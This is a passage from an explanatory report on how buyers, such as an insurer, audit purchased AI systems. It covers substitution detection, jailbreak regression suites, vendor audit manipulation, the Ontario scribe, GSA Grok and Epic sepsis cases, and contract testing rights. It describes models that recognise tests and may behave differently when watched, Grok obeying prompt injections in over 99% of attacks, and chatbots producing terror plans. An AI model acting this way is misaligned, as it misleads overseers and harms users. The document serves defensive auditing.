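A buyer can look for a change by comparing answers. Reading them side by side does not work well, because a model can word the same answer differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test, which asks whether two batches could plausibly have come from the same source. The first batch can come from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date. The test works like this:

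1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each for both batches.
2. Take every pair of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Average these counts within the first batch, within the second, and between the two.
4. Add the two averages from within the batches and subtract twice the average between them.
5. Shuffle all the answers into two random batches, repeat the calculation, and do this 1,000 times.

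If the model has not changed, answers should match about as closely between batches as within them, and the distance from step 4 should be near zero. Suppose answers match in 12 places on average within each batch but in only 9 between batches. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If fewer than 5% of the random shuffles produce a distance at least that large, the buyer can conclude that something has changed.

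In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation, 77.4% of the time. It was much weaker at detecting a mild loss of precision, and weaker too when it compared characters instead of tokens, as a buyer who sees only text must do. Even so, it detected every replacement of one model with another, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

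A host can defeat the test by using a different model for only some of the replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed replies from a quantised model with replies from the original. When 20% came from the quantised model, the test flagged a substitution no more often than it would have by chance.

The test can also raise false alarms. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that it flagged one host's copy of a Mistral model every time. The host's software left out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

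The insurer can use this method to compare its test tenant with the live service. It would ask both systems the same 25 ordinary questions about cover, ten times each, with both using the same policy files. It should remove dates and reference numbers from the replies. Before comparing the two systems, it should compare two batches of replies from the test tenant to check that the method does not report a difference when nothing has changed. If the tenant and the live service differed, the insurer could not rely on its test results until the vendor had explained why. The difference would not show which system was safer.

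### Cheaper ways to detect a change

Newer methods need fewer messages, but most need more control than a finished product allows.

Zhu and colleagues' rank test compares a service with a copy of the model that the tester runs. The tester sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and generates 100 answers per prompt on the copy. For each prompt, the tester uses the copy's token probabilities to score how predictable each answer is, then ranks the service's answer against the copy's 100. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The method works only for models whose weights are public, so nobody outside Anthropic could use it to check Claude.

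Some services return the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x", requested one token in reply, and compared the average probabilities over time. This method could detect a single step of further training. They monitored 189 services from ten hosts for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Two hosts replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it made changes regularly. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned probabilities.

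Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement by using prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. At the lowest randomness setting, a model usually gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make it settle on one of them. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in eight of 53 services. The host's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

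*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests a model by asking it for random numbers, because each model produces some numbers more often than others. The method is designed to catch partial substitution, which the equality test fails to detect. However, a claims assistant might refuse these requests, as well as the factual questions that *KBF* (2026) uses to identify a model by the limits of its knowledge.

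The table gives each method's main results. AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The rank test's figures are averages over every level of substitution, from no replies replaced to all of them replaced.

| Method | Messages per check | Detection | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test | About 250 | 77% for a typical change | Substituting a fifth of replies; formatting differences |
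| Rank test | 100 | 86–90% for hidden jailbreak prompts; 39–64% for heavy quantisation; 5–13% for light | No public weights; light quantisation |
| Token probabilities | 10, with one-token replies | AUC of 0.92 | A host that hides probabilities |
| Evenly split prompts | 15, with one-token replies | AUC of 0.90 | Hidden reasoning; no control over random variation |
| Random numbers | 80 | 85% when a substitute writes 30% of replies | Closely related models; a substitute trained to imitate the original |

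The 85% excludes about a fifth of the model pairs, which were too similar to tell apart reliably.

None of these methods can tell a dangerous change from a harmless one. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the attacks.

### Repeating the attacks

For this, the insurer needs a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that it repeats after each change to see whether anything has got worse. Suppose its suite has 200 attacks. Eight succeeded before an update and 18 succeed afterwards, so the success rate has gone from 4% to 9%. The overall rate is 26 out of 400, or 6.5%, and the usual test for comparing two rates gives:

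z = (0.09 − 0.04) / √(0.065 × 0.935 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.05 / 0.0247 ≈ 2.0

A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so this result is barely significant. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with so few successes, gives a p-value of 0.066, which is not significant at that level. The success rate more than doubled, but the insurer can't be sure that the update made the assistant worse.

The insurer can learn more by comparing the results of each attack, since both runs used the same ones. If the original eight still work and ten others have started working, all ten changes are in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of a split that lopsided would be about 0.2%. But if six of the eight have stopped working and 16 others have started, the totals are the same and the chance is about 5%. The insurer should therefore keep the result of every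 attack as well as the total.

With a suite of 200 attacks, the insurer would miss a real rise from 4% to 9% almost half the time. The table shows how many attacks it needs to detect a rise 80% of the time if it compares only the totals.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Attacks needed in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 14% | 128 |
| 4% | 9% | 381 |
| 4% | 6% | 1,863 |

Comparing individual attacks can reduce these numbers if most attacks give the same result every time. Near-identical attacks increase them, as explained earlier for repeated scenarios.

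Running the suite more often also produces more false alarms. At the 5% level, an insurer that tested every week would expect two or three a year even if nothing changed. It is better to run a cheap change check every week with a stricter threshold, such as 1%, and the full suite every quarter and after any alarm or change notice. If the full suite finds more failures, the insurer can rerun it before acting, unless the new failures are serious. It should compare each result with the original baseline as well as the latest one, or several small rises could go unnoticed.

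The judge has to stay the same too. If the judge is a model and its developer updates it, the failure rate can rise even though the assistant hasn't changed. The insurer can check for this by having the updated judge score the old transcripts. The insurer should also add new attacks whenever the assistant's model changes, because the old suite tests for the old model's weaknesses.

### Models that recognise a test

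Even an unchanged system may behave differently under test, because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, given transcripts, correctly identified tests of its alignment and often their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to six models. For every model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7.

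That result shows the models held information about the difference, but not that they acted on it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it believes actions in a simulation have no consequences. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises are an example of the second risk.

An insurer can measure the effect on its own assistant by writing each attack in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. The obvious version might come from "Test Customer 7" at an address on Example Street, with a policy that started that morning. The other would have an ordinary name, a policy several years old and a few routine emails about a change of car. If the assistant pays one customer more often than the other, the artificial details are affecting the result. The insurer would need several hundred attacks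 in each version to detect a modest difference. A small difference would not prove that the realistic version passed as real, since the model may have recognised both as tests.

### Vendors that recognise a test

A vendor can recognise a test even if the model does not. It knows which account is the test tenant, and the insurer, which had to ask permission to test, has probably told it which week the testers will start and which techniques they will use. The vendor could deliberately tighten the filters for that account or give it a better model, and realistic wording in the test prompts would not prevent this.

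Research on cheating in audits mostly shows what a dishonest firm could do, rather than what firms have done. Cai and colleagues describe a host that compares incoming prompts with well-known benchmarks, then sends any matches to the genuine model and all other prompts to a cheap one. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other tricks, such as presenting a biased sample of decisions as evidence of fairness, or giving fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions.

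A vendor may need to change very few answers to hide a bias. Suppose the insurer submits 400 claims, half under one group of surnames and half under another, and the assistant favours one group by one percentage point. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that the vendor could hide this gap by altering two decisions. If the insurer rechecked 50 random claims through an ordinary account, it would have only a 22% chance of finding an altered one under the paper's formula, even if every recheck were conclusive. Larger gaps are harder to hide. Hiding a ten-point gap would take about 20 altered decisions, and the same 50 rechecks would have a 92% chance of finding one.

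*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a firm can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the questions before answering any. An insurer that uploads its whole test suite in one file gives the vendor that advantage. The vendor can also change its model after passing the audit and still give the same answers to the questions already asked. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) studies how far such changes can go. The insurer should therefore hold back some of its attacks for later rounds.

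### What a buyer can do, and what it costs

Realistic test inputs help against models that can detect tests, and preparing them mainly takes staff time. A claims handler can base invented files on closed claims, replacing every name, address and account number. An invented street name makes a better canary than a string of random characters, which looks like a test.

Mixing tests into ordinary traffic is the best defence against a vendor that treats the test tenant differently. With permission from the vendor and the model developer, the insurer could open policies for a few staff, who would email the live assistant as ordinary customers would. The permission should cover several months without naming the accounts or test dates, though some vendors will refuse these terms. The insurer also has to tell its finance team, keep these policies out of its business figures and recover any payments.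 Staff should send the live service only harmless messages, such as questions about cover and small, ordinary claims. Planted instructions and attempts to reach other customers' files should stay in the test tenant, where a successful attack cannot hurt anyone.

Pinning a version means asking the vendor to keep using one dated release of the model. This gives the insurer time to test the next release before its customers use it. But the pinned model may miss safety improvements, and its developer will eventually withdraw it. The vendor can also still change the system prompt and filters, unless the contract fixes those too. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that customers have no practical way to verify that a pinned version has stayed the same, so the insurer still needs its checks for changes.

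The simplest defence is to retest after each change notice, if the contract requires notices. A suite of 381 attacks uses at least 381 messages each time, and many more if the attacks are conversations. Retesting would be expensive if the vendor updated its product every fortnight, so the insurer could run the full suite for a new model and only the relevant part for a smaller change. The vendor can only give notice of changes it knows about, and its suppliers may not tell it about every change they make.

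A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify what software and weights it has loaded, could provide stronger proof of which model is running. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%, but the first word of each reply took 16% longer to arrive. The buyer then has to trust the hardware maker instead of the host, and the host has to agree to use the system. For the claims assistant, the certificate would also need to cover the vendor's system prompt and filters, or the vendor could change them without affecting it.

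## Cases where buyers' tests found what vendors had missed

Buyers seldom publish tests of the AI systems they buy. Three cases that became public involve a Canadian procurement agency, the US government's purchasing agency and a university hospital in Michigan. Only the US agency's test was adversarial. The other two were validation tests, in which testers gave the system ordinary inputs and checked the outputs.

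### Ontario's AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts notes for the doctor. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, invited vendors to bid for a place on a list of approved scribes. Doctors, therapists and other health professionals could buy from the list but didn't have to.

Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran them through their own systems and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. The evaluators never operated the products, so they had less than black-box access.

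The province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, later went through the evaluators' comments and published the results in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The scribes of all 20 approved vendors had made mistakes:

| Mistake | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented content | 9 |
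| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note | 17 |
| Missed such details in both notes | 6 |

Some AI scribes invented referrals to therapy or orders for blood tests. The notes also included the statement "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. The next doctor to read such a note might skip an examination the patient needed.

Supply Ontario approved these products anyway because accuracy counted for little in the scoring. Bidders first had to declare that their scribes met certain requirements, such as security controls. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points, and 371 points were enough for approval. Accurate notes were worth up to 20 points, or 4% of the total, while a presence in Ontario was worth up to 159. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor with zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still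 have scored 437 points. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Supply Ontario relied on vendors' own statements for much of the rest. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no outside security audit or certificate, and five supplied no assessments of security threats and privacy risks. Vendors only had to describe their procedures for dealing with bias. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* that this reliance was the most significant finding, ahead of the invented content. They have a point, because a doctor who reads a note can correct it but has no way to check where the vendor stores patients' data.

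Because the vendors produced the notes offline, Supply Ontario could not know how many attempts each one had made. If a scribe gets the drug right half the time, a vendor that ran the recording five times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one note with the right drug. Vendors had to sign a statement that their notes were unedited, but a vendor that picked the best of five could have signed it honestly. If any vendor did this, its scribe was worse than the test suggested.

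The audit does not establish whether the vendors knew about the mistakes. They had both the recordings and the notes, so they could have compared them before sending anything.

### What two recordings can show

Twelve of the 20 scribe products recorded the wrong drug at least once in this test, but 60% is not their error rate per consultation.

Two recordings are far too few to estimate that rate for any one product. By the formula for clean trials, a scribe that got the drug right both times could still have a failure rate of up to 78%. For a scribe that was wrong once, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3% to 98.7%. Supply Ontario therefore could not have told a good scribe from a poor one, even if it had given accuracy half the points.

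Combining the vendors' results does not solve the problem, because all 40 notes describe the same two conversations. If one recording contained a drug whose name sounds like another's, that single name could have led 12 scribes to make a mistake. With a different pair of recordings, two scribes might have made mistakes, or all 20. The recordings were also not a random sample of conversations between patients and doctors. A simulated consultation may be clearer than a real one, where a child may be crying or a patient may mention the important symptom only when leaving.

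The rate matters a great deal. If a doctor prescribes a drug to 25 patients a day, a scribe that records the wrong drug 1% of the time would make about one mistake every four working days, while a 20% error rate would mean five a day. A doctor who checks every note might tolerate the first rate, but the second would be unworkable.

Even with only two conversations per scribe, the test did establish that these faults existed, because a single invented blood test is enough to show that a scribe can invent one. Eleven scribes missed key mental-health details in one note and six missed them in both, for a total of 23 notes out of 40. That is too many to call the fault rare, at least in conversations like these two.

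A better test would have required little extra work. A vendor whose scribe entered no wrong drug across 59 varied recordings could have shown a failure rate below 5%. Supply Ontario itself could also have played the recordings to each scribe while the vendor watched.

### How Ontario responded

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, stressed that the mistakes occurred during testing. "That's not actually in operational use with doctors," he told reporters, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026) reports that he also said doctors make the final decisions and scribes save them about five hours of clerical work a week.

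The first part of his reply is weak, because a test before purchase is supposed to show how a product will behave afterwards, and Supply Ontario approved the products that had made the mistakes. It would be a good answer if the vendors had fixed the faults and someone had retested the scribes before doctors could buy them.

Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, made a stronger objection. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), he points out that the systems tested date from 2024, that better ones have appeared since, and that the audit covers how the province chose the scribes, not how they perform today. He is right that nobody should quote the 2024 results as the current error rate. But the age of the results doesn't show that the faults are gone, and Supply Ontario could find out by testing the current versions.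 It would need new recordings, because the vendors have had the old ones for years.

Falk adds that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. OntarioMD advised doctors to do so, but the scribes did not require them to confirm that they had. A buyer that relies on human review should test the reviewers too. It could plant a wrong drug in some simulated notes and count how many doctors notice. The insurer could likewise test its claims handlers by changing a figure in 50 of the assistant's summaries in the test tenant.

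Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future AI tenders and to ask for bias test results, but promised only to "consider" live demonstrations. It refused to give accuracy and security more weight because it considered the combined weight of the two stages appropriate. That argument is less convincing because the first stage checked only the vendors' declarations.

The same audit found that an Ontario ministry had relied on a vendor's test reports for face recognition, which the province plans to use to confirm people's identities when they register for online services. The vendor's sample was too small and did not represent the province's population. People from some groups might therefore face more rejections or delays, and the ministry had no results that would show this. At the time of the audit, the ministry did not plan to raise the remaining gaps with the vendor, according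 to CP24. The ministry has since told the Auditor General that it introduced the service in phases, tested it with a more diverse group of users and let people prove their identity in person instead. The Auditor General's office has not yet verified this.

### Grok and the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole US federal government. In 2025, it considered adding Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. That July, Grok had posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X after someone added a system prompt instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims.

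GSA had set up its own AI safety team and a method for red-teaming models. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the method on the record in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*. The team tests each model in three configurations:

1. It sends prompts to the model without any system prompt, to see how the model behaves by default.
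2. It adds a system prompt and tests again.
3. It replaces this with a "negative" system prompt, presumably one that encourages bad behaviour.

Whitman said the aim was to "attack it from as many angles as possible". GSA had black-box access to the models themselves through its Microsoft, Amazon and Google cloud accounts. It also controlled the system prompt, which buyers of finished products seldom do, so it could separate a model's own behaviour from the effects of the system prompt.

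In September 2025, GSA announced an agreement that let each federal agency buy Grok for 42 cents. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025) reports an unnamed GSA official's account of how the agency had cleared it. The safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias, tried to reproduce the July messages and looked for their cause. The office of the chief data officer then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines.

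The attempt to reproduce the July messages was a limited test. If the instruction used on X caused them, a model without that instruction might behave well, and GSA could not know what xAI would later put in its system prompt. Agencies that use xAI's finished chatbot face this risk, unlike those that write their own system prompt.

Five months later, Grok's safety looked worse. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) quoted a safety report by GSA's AI team. The team wrote that the failures were not limited to unusual cases but "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

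Much of what the public knows about this case comes from people who did not give their names, so the evidence varies in strength:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| GSA tests models with no system prompt, an ordinary one and a negative one | Whitman, in an interview |
| GSA tried to reproduce the July messages and cleared Grok 4 | An unnamed GSA official |
| GSA agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies | GSA's own announcement |
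| Grok tends towards unsafe compliance when unguarded | A GSA report, as quoted by the Wall Street Journal |
| The report went to top GSA officials | Unnamed people |
| GSA kept Grok off its platform for trying out AI models largely because of safety concerns | Unnamed people |
| The National Security Agency found particular security concerns with Grok in a classified review in November 2024 | Unnamed people |
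| Grok is easier than other models to corrupt with manipulated data | Unnamed people who had reviewed it in government |
| GSA followed its established procedures | Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, in a statement |

US Senator Warren (2026) wrote to the Pentagon asking it to explain its plans for Grok and say whether it had put the model through its usual testing. She relied on the Wall Street Journal's article for the concerns at GSA and the National Security Agency, so her letter adds nothing to this evidence.

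The clearance and the later report may be consistent. "Unguarded" most naturally means without a protective system prompt or filters. A model can behave acceptably with those protections and badly without them, and the September decision allowed use only within guidelines. The team may also have tested more thoroughly the second time, or officials may have accepted a doubtful result because they wanted the agreement. The quoted phrase is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because it doesn't give a failure rate or describe the attacks.

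A test from outside government supports the same conclusion. CyberScoop reports that the security firm SplxAI tested Grok 4 without a system prompt, and that the model followed hostile instructions in more than 99% of prompt injection attacks. On the firm's own scale, Grok 4 scored 0.3% for security, compared with 33% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. An agency could easily end up with a similar setup if it connected its own software to the model and wrote only two lines of instructions.

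In November 2026, Congress's watchdog found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as Grok, produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

It is unclear whether xAI had missed the weakness, knew about it, or considered adding protections the customer's job. Neither Musk nor xAI answered the newspaper's questions. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that Pentagon officials had earlier turned Grok down, partly because xAI had done too little red-teaming of its own.

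The findings did not end the purchase. In February 2026, GSA's trial platform displayed xAI's logo but still did not offer Grok. The Pentagon, which has its own xAI contract worth up to $200 million, went ahead. By May, xAI was one of seven companies whose models ran on the department's classified networks, according to Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026).

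Civilian agencies hardly used Grok. Reuters examined the government's list of AI uses for 2025 and found more than 400 entries that named a vendor. Three involved Grok or xAI, compared with 234 for technology based on OpenAI's models. Grok had arrived late in the year, so the low count may not reflect the safety tests. The list leaves out the Pentagon, where one unnamed source told Reuters that many staff preferred competitors' tools. Another person said that xAI had lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs because its chatbot did not meet the requirements, which could have concerned safety, accuracy or something else.

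### Epic's sepsis model

An older case from medicine has much better data. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's electronic health record software included a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan's medical school tested the model on their own hospital's patients and published the results in June 2021. They had the model's scores and records of each patient's outcome, but could not see inside the model. The test covered every adult admitted between December 2018 and October 2019. About 7% of these nearly 40,000 hospital stays involved sepsis.

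The main measure was the AUC, which here is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. Some news reports misreported this as "63% of patients classified correctly", which is a different measure.

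MedCity News (2021) reports that the model also raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients. Even if those patients had included everyone with sepsis, most of the alerts would have been false alarms. Wong said the model fired often but "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. That is about ten times as many as Michigan used, but the two defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes. He considers these codes too imprecise about when sepsis begins, and not what matters to a hospital or its patients.

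An alert is useful only if it arrives before the doctor has acted. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and starts treatment at noon, and the model raises an alert at two o'clock. Buyers who check only whether the model flagged a patient with sepsis would count this as a success. Wong and colleagues would not have, because they left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study by Michigan researchers, which suggested that the model's scores might reflect doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order particular tests or drugs, and those orders could raise the score. The model would then look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

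Any buyer of a prediction tool can have this problem. If an insurer bought a model that flags suspicious claims, and one of its inputs was whether a handler had asked for extra documents, the model could score well by flagging claims the handler already doubted. The insurer would have to test it using only the information available before anyone became suspicious.

Epic changed the product. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported in 2022, from company documents, that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before using it and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic released the second version that November. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version uses a different type of model, trained locally on an international definition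 of sepsis. The timing suggests that outside criticism played a part, though Michigan's was only one of several unfavourable evaluations.

The new version does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 on 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems. But performance varied considerably between institutions, and most of the model's many alerts were still false. Because few patients have sepsis, a model can have a high AUC and still raise mostly false alarms. The insurer's judge model had the same problem, flagging more acceptable replies than wrong ones.

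One hospital's result is also a poor guide to another's. In outside tests, the first version of Epic's sepsis model had AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital at the top of that range could have run the same test as Michigan and concluded that Epic's figures were accurate. The gap also extended beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined outside tests of five Epic models, including one that predicts which patients will miss appointments, and found that they generally scored lower, and much less consistently, than in Epic's own reports.

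### What the cases share

Where the vendor's own tests are known, they measured something other than the fault the buyer found. None of these cases shows that a vendor looked for a fault and failed to find it.

| System | Kind of test | What the buyer had to work with | Had the vendor missed the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario's scribes | Validation | Two notes per product, generated by the vendor | Unclear, but it could have compared the notes with the recordings |
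| Ontario's identity check | No test by the buyer before the audit | The vendor's test report | Unknown; the vendor's sample was too small and unrepresentative to reveal one |
| Grok | Adversarial | The model through cloud services, with control of the system prompt | Unclear; xAI did not comment |
| Epic's sepsis model | Validation | The model's scores and the hospital's patient records | Epic had tested it against a different definition of sepsis |

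A buyer reading a vendor's report should therefore look first at what the vendor counted as a failure, whose data it used and how it configured the product. The problem with Epic's figures was in the definition. A hospital doctor was well placed to spot it, but checking the arithmetic might not have revealed it.

The buyers also found serious faults using simple methods that didn't require the model's weights. Ontario's evaluators compared two notes with two recordings, Michigan compared scores with its own records, and GSA's method included removing the system prompt. These tests worked because the faults were common, and the tests would probably have missed rare or hidden faults.

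Finding a fault often had little effect on the purchase. Ontario's evaluators recorded that products had named the wrong drugs and invented referrals, but every one of those products still passed under the scoring rules. GSA's team reported a broad weakness in a product that the agency had already agreed to offer. Michigan tested the model after hundreds of hospitals had installed it, when withdrawing it meant changing how nurses and doctors worked. A test has more influence when the buyer runs it before signing and has already decided which result would stop the purchase.

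### Tests that nobody publishes

These cases became public by unusual routes. Ontario's results came out more than a year after the evaluators wrote their comments, because the auditor general reports to the legislature. GSA's report reached a newspaper. Michigan's test appeared in a medical journal because the testers were academics, who publish as part of their job. None of the cases involves a private company testing a product for its own use, although companies buy most AI systems.

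Most buyers have good reasons not to publish their test results. Their contracts may restrict publication, and a description of a working attack could help criminals use it on the buyer's own system. A bank that announces its chatbot leaked data in a test will worry its customers, even if it fixed the leak before launch. A buyer whose tests found nothing has little to report.

Readers therefore cannot tell from the published cases how often buyers' tests find faults. Suppose 200 insurers test the same claims assistant, ten find a serious fault, and three of those ten publish. Every published test found a fault, although 95% of all the tests found none. If 150 insurers found a fault instead, but most got the vendor to fix it privately and only three published, the public would still see three cases.

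Medicine is a partial exception because medical researchers also publish favourable results. Some outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model matched the company's figures, so readers can see a range of results. But the hospitals that publish tend to have research staff and good data. A small hospital with neither is less likely to test the model, and its patients may differ most from those in the published studies.

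Adversarial tests are the hardest to learn from. Michigan's validation study gave dates, patient numbers and a definition of sepsis that other hospitals could dispute or copy. The public knows about GSA's red-teaming mainly from a quoted phrase and officials' recollections, and the National Security Agency's review of Grok is classified. Another agency trying to repeat either test would have to design its own attacks.

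## Contract and regulatory rights to test

A buyer has the most influence over a vendor before signing. Once the claims assistant is in service, the vendor can refuse a test, charge for it or take months over a fix. The insurer can only threaten to drop a product its claims handlers depend on. It should therefore negotiate testing rights along with the price.

### A clause for the claims assistant

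The insurer's lawyers could start from the outline below. The periods are opening positions for negotiation.

| Part | Outline wording | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The insurer may use jailbreaks, planted instructions and attempts to extract prompts or records, and may repeat them often enough to measure a failure rate. It may send harmless test claims to the live service without notice. | Usage policies that ban bypassing safeguards or allow only one proof of concept |
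| Test tenant | The vendor will provide a test tenant with the live model, system prompt and filters, a dummy payment ledger and no route to outside systems. | Tests that endanger customers or examine a different system |
| Permission | Before the service starts, the vendor will obtain written permission for these methods from the model developer and the cloud host. It will do so again before changing either firm. | The vendor's inability to waive other firms' rules |
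| Suspension | The vendor will not suspend the insurer for authorised tests. It will run them through a separate account that the developer knows about. | A test that shuts down the live service |
| Logs | For each test message, the vendor will supply the model version, filter decisions, retrieved passages and tool requests within two working days. | Not knowing which layer stopped an attack |
| Versions | The vendor will pin the model version and give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, system prompt, filters, search or tools. It will report emergency changes the same day. | Results that no longer describe the live service |
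| Fixes | The vendor will fix high-severity faults within five working days and medium ones within 30. Until then, the insurer may switch off the affected function and stop paying for it. | Findings that lead to nothing |
| Retests | The insurer may repeat its tests every quarter and after every fix or change. | Having to take the vendor's word that a fault has gone |
| Disclosure | The insurer may report findings at once to its regulator, its hired testers, the model developer and the cloud host. It may tell the vendor's other customers after a fix or after 90 days. Nobody may publish a working attack. | Secrecy terms |

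The insurer should ask for copies of the permission letters. If the vendor only promises that it has permission and is wrong, the developer can still cut off the account, and the insurer is left with a claim for damages.

No vendor can guarantee that a model developer won't suspend its account, so the contract should also specify what happens if the developer cuts off the live service. The contract might require the vendor to switch to a second model within a few hours and to bear the losses unless the insurer's testers went beyond the agreed methods. The insurer would then have to test the second model too, because customers would be using it during a suspension.

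A contract that sets deadlines for fixes also needs a realistic definition of a fix. A vendor given five days to remove a weakness may block only the exact wording in the insurer's report. The contract could accept as a fix a limit written in ordinary code, such as a rule that payments go only to the account on the policy. For other faults, the insurer could retest the system with 20 new variations of the attack and accept the fix if the system meets an agreed pass mark.

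The contract should also allow launch only if the assistant passes the first test. In Ontario, AI scribes that recorded the wrong drug were still approved because accuracy had no minimum score. The insurer can attach its minimum scores to the contract and make payment due only once the assistant meets them.

### Financial rules in the EU

Some buyers can cite a law or a regulator when they ask for these terms. The strongest example is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025. It covers banks and insurers and extends to their technology suppliers, as DORA TLPT's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 · Article 26* explains.

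Article 30 of DORA sets out what a financial firm's technology contracts must contain. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. It must also require the supplier to cooperate in the firm's threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers. If an audit would affect the supplier's other customers, the two sides can agree on a different form of assurance.

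Only firms that the authorities designate have to run threat-led tests. Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025) describes the detailed rules, which bind those firms. They must test at least once every three years, and the attackers work on live systems for at least 12 weeks, according to DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*. The firm's defenders don't know about the test. Suppliers' staff can join the small team that manages the test, according to the definition in Glama's copy of the rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*.

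A test every three years is too infrequent for an assistant whose model may change several times a year, and the attackers may choose a route that does not involve the assistant. The audit right is more useful from day to day. But neither provision was written with jailbreaks in mind, so a firm should still name its methods in the contract. The insurer in this example sells its policies in Britain, so DORA would cover only a subsidiary in the EU.

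### Guidance for US banks

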